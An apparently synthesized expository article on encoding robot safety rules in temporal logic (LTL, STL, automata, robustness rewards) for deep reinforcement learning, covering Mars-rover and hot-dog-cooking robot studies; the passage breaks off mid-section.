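# Temporal-logic safety constraints in deep reinforcement learning for motion planning

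## How safety rules for a robot are written in temporal logic

Motion planning means choosing movements that let a robot complete a task without harming itself or anything near it. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to choose these movements by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Rules are awkward to express as rewards. A person can understand "Never enter the crater, and visit A, then B", but it is not obvious how many points the robot should gain for visiting B or lose for falling into the crater. Since the 2010s, roboticists have therefore tried writing such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about sequences of events. They then build the formulas into the network's training or into software that sits between the network and the motors.

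### The robot as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. They account for uncertainty in the robot's motion, such as when wheels slip or ground gives way. In *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) model a simulated Mars rover near the Victoria crater as an MDP. The state is the rover's position on a satellite image covering about 747 by 530 metres. The action is a heading, along which the rover moves a random distance of at most 10 metres.

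A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. After each step the robot receives a reward r, and the return of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

U^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its original value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of one percent. Temporal logic doesn't discount later events, so falling into the crater at step 1,000 breaks the rule "never enter the crater" as much as falling in at step 1.

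Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return from experience alone, when the transition probabilities are unknown. If there are finitely many states and actions, a program can keep a table of estimated returns, one for each state-action pair. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, converges to the correct table under mild conditions if training visits every pair infinitely often.

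A robot's position and steering angle are continuous, so the table would need infinitely many entries. Dividing the ranges into a grid works for small problems, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, the number of discrete actions grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom. An arm with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million actions. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with function approximators, often two neural networks, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates its long-run value. The networks produce outputs even for states that were never visited in training, but the convergence proofs for tables do not apply to them.

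### Linear temporal logic

A temporal-logic formula refers to atomic propositions such as "crater" rather than raw coordinates, so a labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true there. For the rover, L(s) is {crater} for a position inside the rim, {A} or {B} at the two targets, and the empty set on plain ground. A trajectory s₀s₁s₂… thus yields a sequence of label sets L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, and whether the trajectory satisfies the formula depends only on this sequence. The rover can therefore satisfy the formula and still enter the crater, whatever the training method. This can happen if the map places the rim two metres too far in, or if the rover, which covers up to 10 metres in a step, clips a corner of the crater between two labelled positions.

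Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for the verification of computer programs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators that refer to time:

- ○φ, "next": φ holds from the following step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates *true* U φ.
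- □φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

*Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) has a rover visit ten spots around the Victoria crater in order while never entering it. With two targets in place of ten, the mission becomes

□¬crater ∧ ◇(A ∧ ◇B)

The formula requires the rover to stay outside the crater at every step, and to reach A at some step and B later. The rover may pass through B before reaching A, as long as it returns to B afterwards, and it has no deadline. Adding the clause (¬B) U A forbids the early visit to B.

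The order of the symbols matters too. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which the robot should always avoid obstacles, and writes the avoidance part as ¬□U, where U stands for the obstacles. That formula literally means "not always in an obstacle", so a robot satisfies it by spending a single step outside one. The formula that matches the description is □¬U. A reader can tell what was intended, but a program that translates formulas mechanically would produce the wrong automaton.

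Nesting the operators expresses other kinds of task. □◇A means that the rover keeps returning to A forever, and ◇□A means that it eventually reaches A and stays there. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training one policy for many formulas, calls these patterns recurrence and persistence and lists them with safety and liveness as the behaviours that LTL can express.

### Distances and deadlines

In LTL, variables are only true or false, and time is measured in steps rather than seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, removes both restrictions. Its atomic statements can compare a real-valued signal with a constant, as in x < 6, and its temporal operators have a time window. The formula φ U_[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds throughout the interval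 between t and t′. The windowed forms of "eventually" and "always" are derived from this operator as in LTL.

The logic came out of circuit testing. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give the example of a voltage-like signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300:

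□( |x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → ◇_[0,600] □_[0,300] (|x| < 1)) )

Let d be the rover's distance from the crater's rim and d_A its distance from target A, both in metres. Then the formula □_[0,900](d > 5) ∧ ◇_[0,300](d_A < 1) requires the rover to stay more than 5 metres from the rim for 900 seconds and to come within 1 metre of A in the first 300. Because the signals d and d_A are numbers, we can also measure by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. This margin is called the robustness degree, and some researchers use it directly as a reward.

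### Rules that a finite trajectory can break

The two halves of the rover's formula are different kinds of property, and the kind determines which methods can enforce each half. □¬crater is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property P as a safety property if every infinite trajectory σ that violates P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ violates P for every continuation β, so nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) adds that there is always a shortest beginning that violates the property, and its last step can be identified as the violation.

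◇(A ∧ ◇B) is a liveness property, which means that any finite trajectory can be extended to one that satisfies it. A rover that has sat still for a year has not violated the property, because it could still drive to A and then to B. It violates the property only if it never does so over an infinite trajectory.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the rover's formula is already divided this way. They also note that the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, while a liveness proof shows that some measure of the remaining work cannot keep shrinking forever. A device that vetoes dangerous actions can therefore enforce the safety part of the formula, given a good enough model. Vetoes alone will not bring the rover to B, because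 a parked rover also satisfies □¬crater.

Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. The formula ◇A is a liveness property, but ◇_[0,300]A is a safety property because once 300 seconds have passed without a visit to A, nothing the robot does later can satisfy it.

These definitions count every sequence of states as a continuation, including physically impossible ones. A rover sliding down loose scree towards the rim has not yet violated □¬crater, even if no steering command could save it. Waiting for a violation would be too late, so the methods with the strongest guarantees use a stricter test. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) counts an action as verified safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified safe action. By induction, a robot that starts in a state with such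 an action, and takes only such actions, always has another one available.

### The rover's automaton

To use a formula in training, a program must track the rover's progress toward satisfying it at each step, which it can do with a Büchi automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and a set of accepting states, and a transition rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the label set just read. Because the input never ends, the automaton accepts a sequence if its run visits accepting states infinitely often, rather than if the run ends in one.

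The rover's formula needs four states, if A, B and the crater do not overlap:

| State | Meaning | On {crater} | On {A} | On {B} | On plain ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | A still to come | q₃ | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | A done, B still to come | q₃ | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ (accepting) | A and then B done | q₃ | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |
| q₃ (sink) | has been in the crater | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

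The state q₃ is a non-accepting sink. Every label leads back to it, so a run that enters it can never satisfy the formula. The arrow from q₂ to q₃ is easy to forget, but it is necessary because □¬crater still applies after the rover finishes the tour. If the rover reaches B and later falls into a crater, the run violates the formula.

For example, a rover might start on plain ground, pass over B, ground, A, ground and B in that order, and then cross only plain ground. The first visit to B leaves the automaton in q₀ because the rover has not yet visited A. At A the automaton moves to q₁, and it stays there while the rover crosses the next stretch of ground. At the second visit to B it moves to q₂, where it remains. The run therefore visits q₂ infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it.

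A second rover goes to A, falls into the crater, climbs out and drives on to B. Its run goes from q₀ to q₁ to the sink q₃ and stays there, even though the rover visited both targets in the right order. A third rover never moves, so its run stays in q₀ and never enters the sink. The automaton still rejects this run because it violates the liveness half of the formula, although no single step caused the violation.

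In this automaton each label set leads to exactly one next state. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. For ◇□A, "eventually stay at A", it would require detecting, on some arrival at A, that the rover will never leave again. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula by allowing several runs for one trajectory, but that is awkward for a learner that needs one definite state at each step. Deterministic Rabin automata keep a single run by using a more complicated acceptance condition, but translation into them can make the automaton doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes.

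Much of the work on robots uses a compromise, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an initial part and a deterministic part that contains all the accepting states, with jumps from the first to the second that consume no label. Software can construct one for any LTL formula. During training, each jump becomes an extra action for the policy. For ◇□A, taking the jump commits the rover to staying at A, and the run can no longer be accepted if the rover leaves.

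### Why the reward needs the automaton's state

Suppose A lies to the west of the starting point and B to the east. The rover must first go west to A, then pass back through the starting point and continue east to B. A policy that depends only on position can do this only by chance, because it treats both visits to the starting point the same way. A reward that depends only on position has a similar problem, because reaching B should earn points only if the rover has already visited A, and its position at B is the same in either case.

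The automaton's state is exactly the missing piece of memory. The product MDP takes as its state the pair (s, q), where s is the robot's state and q the automaton's. Its transitions are

P⊗( (s′, q′) | (s, q), a ) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot moves as before, and the automaton then reads the label of the state where the robot has arrived. Yuan and colleagues use this convention. Others, including Cai and colleagues, have the automaton read the label of the state the robot is leaving, so a fall sends the automaton to the sink one step later.

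The reward on the product can be as simple as +1 for entering q₂ and −1 for entering q₃. It depends only on the current transition, as an MDP requires, so standard algorithms apply. The policy receives both s and q, so at the starting point it can go west when q is q₀ and east when q is q₁. Cai and colleagues describe this as a memoryless policy on the product yielding a finite-memory policy on the original MDP.

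This memory enlarges the state space, to four times the original for the rover and more for longer missions. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes how the program can avoid building this larger space in advance by storing the current q in a variable and updating it from the labels observed at each step. This works even when the transition probabilities are unknown.

The product also gives a precise measure of how well a policy obeys the formula, called the satisfaction probability. This is the probability that a trajectory from the given start produces a run that visits accepting states infinitely often. It differs from the return. Discounted rewards of +1 and −1 favour policies that reach B quickly, and a quick policy may run closer to the rim than a cautious one. Whether the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability depends on the rewards and the discount,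 and has to be proved for each scheme.

### What "safe" can mean

Papers on robot learning call a policy safe on the strength of very different claims. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, order them in three levels. At the lowest, the method only encourages the robot to keep the rule, through a penalty or through a limit on the average cost:

E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1} ] ≤ d

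For the rover, c could be 1 for each step inside the crater. A budget of d = 2 would then allow a fall in every run. A budget below 1 does limit the probability of a fall, because the probability of at least one crater step cannot exceed the expected number of such steps. With d = 0.1, the rover falls in at most one run in ten, but this is an average over starting points. If a tenth of the runs begin on one bad slope, the budget permits a fall in every one of those. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects to average-cost methods on these grounds, since meeting the budget gives no safety probability for a particular starting state. Discounting the cost weakens the bound further, because late falls hardly count.

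At the middle level, the robot must keep the rule with probability at least p. Brunke and colleagues apply this condition to each time step separately, while the satisfaction probability of an LTL formula covers the whole trajectory. If a rover avoids the crater with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, its probability of avoiding the crater for 1,000 steps is 37 percent, and its probability of satisfying □¬crater over an infinite run is zero.

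Even papers that use LTL make different claims about probability. Yuan and colleagues define a policy as satisfying a formula if the probability of satisfaction is above zero, so a policy that sent the rover into the crater in 99 runs out of 100 would still satisfy it. Cai and colleagues aim for the policy with the highest achievable probability of satisfaction, which is a much better target but still depends on the terrain. If the best possible policy succeeds only 60% of the time on difficult ground, a rover following it will still fail 40% of the time.

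At the top level, the robot never breaks the rule. Guaranteeing this requires knowledge of the system that learning from rewards does not. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including its disturbances, and say that the approach does not apply without one. They also report that practitioners often weaken the rule so that a collision that another vehicle makes unavoidable does not count as a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that hard constraints tend to make robots conservative, and recommends them where a single violation is catastrophic.

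Any of these claims may cover the training period, or only the finished policy. A robot that learns about the crater from penalties has to fall in to receive one. In a simulator the fall only takes time, but on a physical rover it ends the experiment. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods with hard guarantees both during and after training, which excludes methods that only verify a policy after training. They place rewards derived from temporal logic in the lowest group, with the soft constraints. Some algorithms that use these rewards provably converge to a policy that satisfies the formula as well as any policy can, but the robot may break the rule during training.

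## Robots rewarded for how well they satisfy a formula

Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, and the robustness degree can serve as that reward because it measures how well the robot's behaviour satisfies a formula. The designer writes the rule and a program derives the reward, so nobody has to choose the penalty for a collision. Calin Belta of Boston University and several groups of co-authors worked on this idea from 2016, and by 2019 they had two robot arms cooking and serving a hot dog. *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) describes that experiment. The reward there is no longer the robustness of the whole task, because that score depends on everything the robot has done so far and is available only at the end.

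### Computing the robustness degree

The robustness degree ρ of a formula at time t follows from the scores of its parts:

- ρ(f(s) < c, t) = c − f(s_t)
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(□_[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(◇_[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times

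"And" and "always" take the minimum score because one failing part or moment makes the formula false. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. "φ until ψ" uses both. For each moment at which ψ might come true, it takes the minimum of ψ's score at that moment and φ's scores before then, and the final score is the maximum of these minima.

Suppose the tip of a robot arm must always stay outside an obstacle of radius 0.5 and must at some point come within 0.2 of a goal. It takes three positions:

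| Step | Distance to obstacle's centre | Obstacle margin | Distance to goal | Goal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The score for the "always" part is the minimum of the obstacle margins, −0.1. The score for the "eventually" part is the maximum of the goal margins, 0.05. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, −0.1. The score is negative because the arm hit the obstacle, which violates the formula even though the arm reached its goal. A positive score always means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but a score of exactly zero doesn't determine whether it does.

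The size of the score can also show how much disturbance a trajectory tolerates. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) points out that a trajectory with robustness ε still satisfies its formula if a disturbance shifts it by less than ε at every step. This holds when f is a distance, because moving the arm by 10 centimetres changes a distance by at most 10 centimetres. It doesn't hold when f is a squared distance or the opening of a gripper in percent.

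### Giving the learner a memory

The robustness score depends on the past, just as the rover's reward for reaching B depended on whether it had already visited A. An arm that has cut through the obstacle can't finish with a score above −0.1, while an arm at the same spot that avoided it can still finish with a positive score. The score is also undefined until the trajectory is complete.

Aksaray and colleagues dealt with this by including the recent past in the state. They divided the robot's surroundings into cells and defined a new model, the τ-MDP, in which each state is the last τ cells the robot occupied. The value of τ depends on how many time steps the inner part of the formula spans. For "at every moment, visit A within two steps and B within two steps", the inner part spans two steps, so τ is 3. Each window of three cells has its own robustness, and the score of the whole formula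 is the minimum over the windows.

The number of possible windows grows quickly with their length. On a grid of 16 cells, where the robot can stay put or move to any neighbouring cell, there are 676 possible windows of three cells and about 480 million of ten. The method also covers only formulas with one outer "always" or "eventually" and at most one more level of these operators inside it.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, changed the learning algorithm rather than the state. They used relative entropy policy search, which samples complete trajectories instead of estimating the value of individual states. It computes the robustness R of each trajectory and weights the trajectory in proportion to exp(R/η), where η controls how far one update can move the policy. It then shifts the policy's parameters towards the weighted average. Because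 the algorithm scores each trajectory as a whole, the state doesn't need to include the history. The drawback is that the robot receives one number for an episode of 100 to 500 steps, with no indication of which actions contributed to it.

The same paper introduced truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). Its atomic statements are inequalities between real numbers, as in STL, but its operators need no time windows, and its formulas apply to finite trajectories of any length. The paper avoided time windows because a robot putting a beer in the fridge has no particular deadline for opening the door, and a badly chosen window could rule out a task the robot can do. TLTL also has a "then" operator, where φ T ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ held at least once before it.

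Some formulas change meaning when the trajectory is finite. Li and colleagues describe ◇□(d_g < 0.2), where d_g is the distance to the goal, as reaching the goal and staying there. But on a finite trajectory, an arm satisfies the formula if it is at the goal on the last step, because "always" (□) then covers only that step.

For the hot dog robots, Li and colleagues went back to using an automaton. They translate a TLTL formula into an automaton whose arrows carry conditions such as "inside A and outside D". At each step, the program computes the robustness of the conditions on all arrows that lead onward from the current state, ignoring arrows into trap states, which are sinks like the rover's q₃. The reward is the highest of these numbers.

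Suppose a robot must visit A or B, then C, and always avoid D, where every region has a radius of 1 metre. The robot is 4 metres from the centre of A, 7 from B and 3 from D. "Inside A" has a margin of −3 and "outside D" a margin of 2, so the arrow condition for A scores the lower of the two, −3. The condition for B scores −6. The reward is the higher of these scores, −3, and it rises as the robot approaches A. Once the robot is inside A, the automaton moves on and the reward depends on progress towards C. Sometimes an arrow depends only on something the robot can't influence, such as whether a customer has arrived. The reward is then minus the size of the robot's action, so the robot learns to wait.

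This reward arrives at every step and depends only on the automaton's state and the robot's next position, so standard algorithms apply. But the sum of these rewards isn't the robustness of the task, and the policy with the highest sum may not complete the task. Suppose the edge of C is 10 metres from A, and the robot covers a metre per step. After entering A, it collects −9, −8 and so on up to 0 on the way to C, a total of −45. If it hovers a centimetre outside A, it loses only 5 points in 500 steps. Unless finishing the task earns a large bonus, hovering gives a higher total. Li and colleagues call their reward greedy and suggest that, when an automaton contains cycles, it be replaced with potential-based rewards, which depend on changes in a score rather than its level.

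### From toast to hot dogs

In their first 2016 experiments, Li and colleagues used a simulated three-joint arm moving in a plane to compare robustness with two conventional rewards. One gave fixed points, such as 5 for reaching the goal and −2 for touching an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights tuned by a grid search. With one goal and two obstacles, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. With three goals to visit in order and three obstacles, robustness did much better than either, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed points. These comparisons scored every policy by robustness, which favours the policy trained on it.

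A physical Baxter robot then learned to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required it to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep its gripper closed until then, and keep it open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, with each attempt lasting about six seconds. The finished policy succeeded in all ten test trials, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent. When trained with a hand-written reward, the robot failed because it never learned when to open its gripper.

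The researchers removed the toaster for training, so the arm could pass through the space where the toaster would have been. Each time the arm entered that space, it received a penalty based on robustness, which grew the deeper it went. The arm learned to avoid the toaster from these repeated penalties.

In the 2019 experiment, a Jaco arm with seven joints cooked hot dogs and Baxter served them. Jaco had to turn on the grill, place a sausage on it, wait, move the sausage to a bun, apply ketchup and turn the grill off. Baxter had to serve the hot dog, but only after detecting both a finished hot dog and a customer. A motion-capture system tracked the plates, the grill and the ketchup, and a camera recognised the finished hot dog.

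Li and colleagues added a knowledge base of formulas that are always true, such as "the gripper is not both open and closed". Combining these with the task removes impossible transitions from the automaton. The final automaton had 22 states for cooking and 8 for serving. A separate layer of control barrier functions corrected actions that would have led to a trap state.

Training took six hours for cooking and three for serving, all in simulation. The policy output a path for the gripper rather than joint commands, which made the policy easier to transfer to the real arms. Each episode started with the automaton in a random state, so that Jaco could practise with the ketchup before it had learned to use the grill.

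The team compared four versions of the method: the automaton reward alone, with the barrier functions, with the knowledge base, and with both. They also trained two imitation learners, behaviour cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), on 200 demonstrations per robot. Each policy ran for 30 trials of 400 steps with the plates and the ketchup in random positions. A trial counted as a success if its robustness was above zero.

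The barrier functions improved the success rate noticeably. The knowledge base also helped, mainly with serving, where the automaton has more branches to prune. Sheeley reports in *Robot Reinforcement*, Boston University's account of the work, that both robots did best with everything combined. Neither imitation learner managed to cook. GAIL had a slightly higher success rate at serving, but behaviour cloning failed at that too. The imitation learners' paths often resembled the demonstrations but missed the target positions by too much for a positive score.

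The policy takes the automaton's state as an input, so the team could start the robot at any stage and measure its progress there. Jaco took longer to learn to turn on the grill than to move to a position, because it received the reward for the switch only when the switch flipped.

The safety results depended on the barrier functions. When the team replaced them with a penalty for leaving the safe region, the worst violations shrank as training went on, but the penalty could not guarantee safety while the robots were learning.

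### Positive scores and positive averages

The success criterion of the 2019 experiment is sound because it applies to one trial at a time. A learner that uses robustness as its reward instead maximises the average over many runs, which can be positive even when some runs violate the formula. For example, a policy that scores 0.3 on 99 runs and −1 on one run averages 0.287, so the learner would favour it over a policy that scores 0.25 on every run and never violates the formula.

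Aksaray and colleagues tested two policies on a 16-cell grid, where a robot had to keep alternating between two neighbouring regions and each move had a 7 percent chance of going astray. The policy trained on robustness had an average score of 0.422 over 500 runs and satisfied the formula in 93.6 percent of them. The other policy, trained only on whether a window satisfied the inner formula, averaged 0.084 and succeeded in 73.2 percent. Its average score was positive even though it violated the formula in more than a quarter of its runs.

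The policy trained on robustness also had a higher success rate than the policy trained to maximise the probability of success, so the latter cannot have reached that maximum. Aksaray and colleagues attribute this result to partial credit. Robustness gives a near miss a higher score than a wide one, so the learner has a direction in which to improve, while a yes-or-no reward leaves it searching at random until it happens to succeed.

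If the score has a maximum M, an average score of m implies a success rate of at least m/M, because violating runs score at most zero and satisfying runs score at most M. In the grid test M was 0.5, because the robot always stood in the middle of a cell one unit wide. An average of 0.422 therefore implies a success rate of at least 84 percent, while an average of 0.084 implies only that it is at least 17 percent. The bound is useful when the average is close to M. It also requires the true average, which a finite number of test runs can only estimate.

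### What the minimum hides and what smoothing costs

Only the −0.1 at the last step of the arm's trajectory affected the score. If the arm had come twice as close to the goal, or kept further from the obstacle at the first two steps, the score would still have been −0.1. An arm that spends 100 steps at a depth of 0.1 inside the obstacle gets the same score as one that reaches that depth for a single step, so moving out of the obstacle for 99 of those steps would not raise its score.

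Li and colleagues see an advantage in having the reward focus on whichever part of the task the robot is satisfying least well. They also note the danger when the parts use different scales. Baxter's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, while its distances to the toaster were fractions of a metre. Without rescaling, a slightly wrong gripper position would have outweighed any collision. They rescaled the gripper scores by hand, which brings back some of the guesswork that robustness was meant to remove.

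A common remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth function to which every step contributes. Aksaray and colleagues used the log-sum-exp function, mainly because Q-learning needs a sum of rewards. For n numbers x₁, …, x_n and a constant β > 0, it satisfies

max(x) ≤ (1/β) log(e^{βx₁} + … + e^{βx_n}) ≤ max(x) + (log n)/β

The smooth maximum is never less than the true maximum, so it can give a positive score to a run that fails an "eventually" requirement. Suppose a robot spends eight steps just outside its goal, with a margin of −0.02 at each step. With β = 50, the smooth score is −0.02 + (log 8)/50 ≈ 0.022, which is positive even though the robot never reached the goal. Subtracting (log n)/β, where n is the number of steps, ensures that a positive score means the requirement was satisfied, but some runs that barely succeed then score below zero.

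The smooth minimum used for "always" never exceeds the true minimum, so any error understates how well the robot satisfies the formula. A robot that keeps a margin of 0.02 from an obstacle for eight steps scores −0.022 instead of 0.02, and learns to keep a little further away.

A larger β shrinks the error but makes the rewards extreme. For an "eventually" formula, Aksaray and colleagues dropped the logarithm and gave a reward of e^{βr} at each step, where r is the robustness of the current window. With their β of 50, a robustness of 1.5 gives a reward of about 4 × 10³². They note that larger values of β slow learning.

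Dropping the logarithm also undermines the main theorem, which says that the learned policy's expected robustness is within about (log n)/β of the best possible. The proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum of exponentials also has the highest expected logarithm of that sum. This holds if every run of a policy gets the same score, but can fail if scores vary. Suppose one policy always scores 0.4, while another scores 0.5 in a tenth of its runs and −1 in the rest. With β = 50, the expected reward is about 5 × 10⁸ for the first and 7 × 10⁹ for the second, so the learner would choose the policy that fails nine times out of ten. For "always" formulas, where the reward is −e^{−βr}, the distortion makes the learner more cautious, because a bad violation lowers the expected reward far more than good runs can raise it.

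Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness uses averages that keep the correct sign. If every margin x_i in an "and" or an "always" is positive, the score is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + x_i, minus 1. Otherwise, it is the sum of the negative margins divided by n, the total number of margins. The arm's obstacle margins of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 score −0.033. If the last margin were 0.1, the score would be 0.32. Every step now counts and the sign is right, but the size of the score no longer measures how large a disturbance the robot can tolerate. In the example that scores 0.32, a push of 0.1 would still be enough to reach the obstacle.

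### Robustness rewards in 2025 and 2026

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) measured how much the robustness score contributes when it is one reward among several. On ten STL tasks for a simulated point moving in a plane, a policy trained on the robustness score alone succeeded 11.73 percent of the time. Adding a penalty for entering forbidden regions raised this to 46.85 percent, and adding the distance to the current subgoal raised it to 84.59 percent. The full method reached 88.99 percent.

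That distance is available at every step because the method fixes the timing in advance. "Reach A and reach B within 160 steps" might become "be at A at step 35 and at B at step 120", which gives the robot one target at a time. During training the program tries many such schedules, and afterwards the critic picks the most promising one. This succeeded in 86.46 percent of cases on a simulated quadrotor and 61.57 percent on a four-legged robot, while most of the competing methods stayed below 10 percent. One competitor, the τ-MDP of 2016, nearly matched the new method on the moving point but fell far behind on the other robots. The competitors also had ten attempts from each starting point, and only the best one counted. Meng and colleagues give no guarantee that training finds the best policy, and their method doesn't cover tasks that contain "or" or have the form □◇A.

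Other recent work aims to provide a useful score before the trajectory ends. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses robustness intervals, which contain every final score still possible. After the arm's first two steps, with obstacle margins of 0.6 and 0.3, the final score can't exceed 0.3. After the third step, it can't exceed −0.1, so the program can detect the failure without waiting for the episode to end. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bases its reward on a spatiotemporal tube, a region of allowed states that changes over time.

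In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate the STL formula into an automaton with a clock and base the reward on how much of the automaton's probability is in accepting states. They do this instead of maximising expected robustness, which can favour a policy that scores very high on a few runs but often violates the formula. The margin still affects the reward, because a robot exactly on the boundary of a region counts as half inside it and one well within counts as fully inside. This encourages the robot to keep its distance from the edge. In their simulations, this method produced higher satisfaction rates than robustness rewards did, and also higher robustness scores.

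They also prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. That return requires the full reward at every step, which a robot can't earn before it reaches its first target. Lower returns are harder to interpret because the reward averages over the parts of an "and", so a policy that always meets one requirement and never the other still earns some reward.

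## A simulated Mars rover rewarded for progress through an automaton

Rewarding the rover each time its automaton enters an accepting state is simpler than using robustness as the reward. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate used a reward of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics* (2020) to train a simulated rover on satellite images of Mars. Cai and colleagues extended the method in 2021 and stated a theorem that links the reward to the probability of satisfying the formula. Later researchers have replaced the training algorithm with newer ones but kept the reward.

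### A list of targets still to visit

In the 2020 version, the rover had to visit twelve points along the rim of the Victoria crater once, in order. In the 2021 version, it has to keep visiting all twelve forever, in any order, without entering the crater:

□◇V₁ ∧ □◇V₂ ∧ … ∧ □◇V₁₂ ∧ □¬crater

Cai and colleagues translate the formula into a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets instead of one and accepts a run only if the run visits each set infinitely often. The automaton for the twelve points has 13 states and 12 accepting sets.

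The state of this kind of automaton doesn't always record what the robot has just done. In one of the paper's smaller tasks, a ball must keep visiting Region 1 and Region 2. The automaton is in q₁ while the ball is in Region 1, in q₂ while it is in Region 2, and in q₀ while it is in the free space between them. The ball should go to Region 2 after leaving Region 1, and back to Region 1 after leaving Region 2. But at any given point in free space, the ball's position and the automaton state are the same in both cases, so a deterministic policy sends it the same way, and one of the regions is never visited again.

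The paper makes this argument with a model that treats the free space as a single state. On open ground, the ball can avoid the problem by travelling in a loop, going out by one path and back by another, so that its position shows which leg it is on. It can't do this if the regions are connected by a narrow passage, and even on open ground the learner would have to discover the loop.

Cai and colleagues solve the problem by adding to the state a list T of the accepting sets that the robot has not yet visited in the current round. The policy now receives (s, q, T). When the ball enters Region 1, the program gives the reward and removes Region 1 from the list. The ball gets no further reward for staying there while Region 2 is still on the list. Once the list is empty, a new round begins. For the twelve points at the crater, T is a string of twelve zeros and ones.

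Hasanbeig and colleagues kept a similar list, but they used it only to compute the reward and did not show it to the policy. The rover's policy did not need the list because the rover's automaton tracks progress through the targets in order. In another task, a cart must keep moving between a yellow zone and a green one. The states of that task's automaton record which zone the cart must reach next, so they provide the memory that the policy would otherwise lack.

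### A return that approaches a probability

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each accepting visit, with an ordinary discount factor of 0.99. One policy has a 60 percent chance of reaching a place where every step is an accepting visit, and otherwise fails. A second policy always succeeds, but makes an accepting visit only every tenth step. The first has an expected return of 60 and the second about 10.5, so maximizing expected return favors the policy that fails 40 percent of the time.

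To avoid this, Cai and colleagues adapted a scheme that Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic published in 2020, which uses two discounts:

- In an accepting state whose set is still on the list, the reward is 1 − r_F, and everything that follows counts r_F times as much.
- In any other state the reward is 0, and everything that follows counts γ_F times as much.

In the experiments, r_F is 0.99 and γ_F is 0.9999. A visit to an accepting state therefore gives a reward of 0.01 and discounts later rewards by 1 percent, while an ordinary step discounts them by 0.01 percent.

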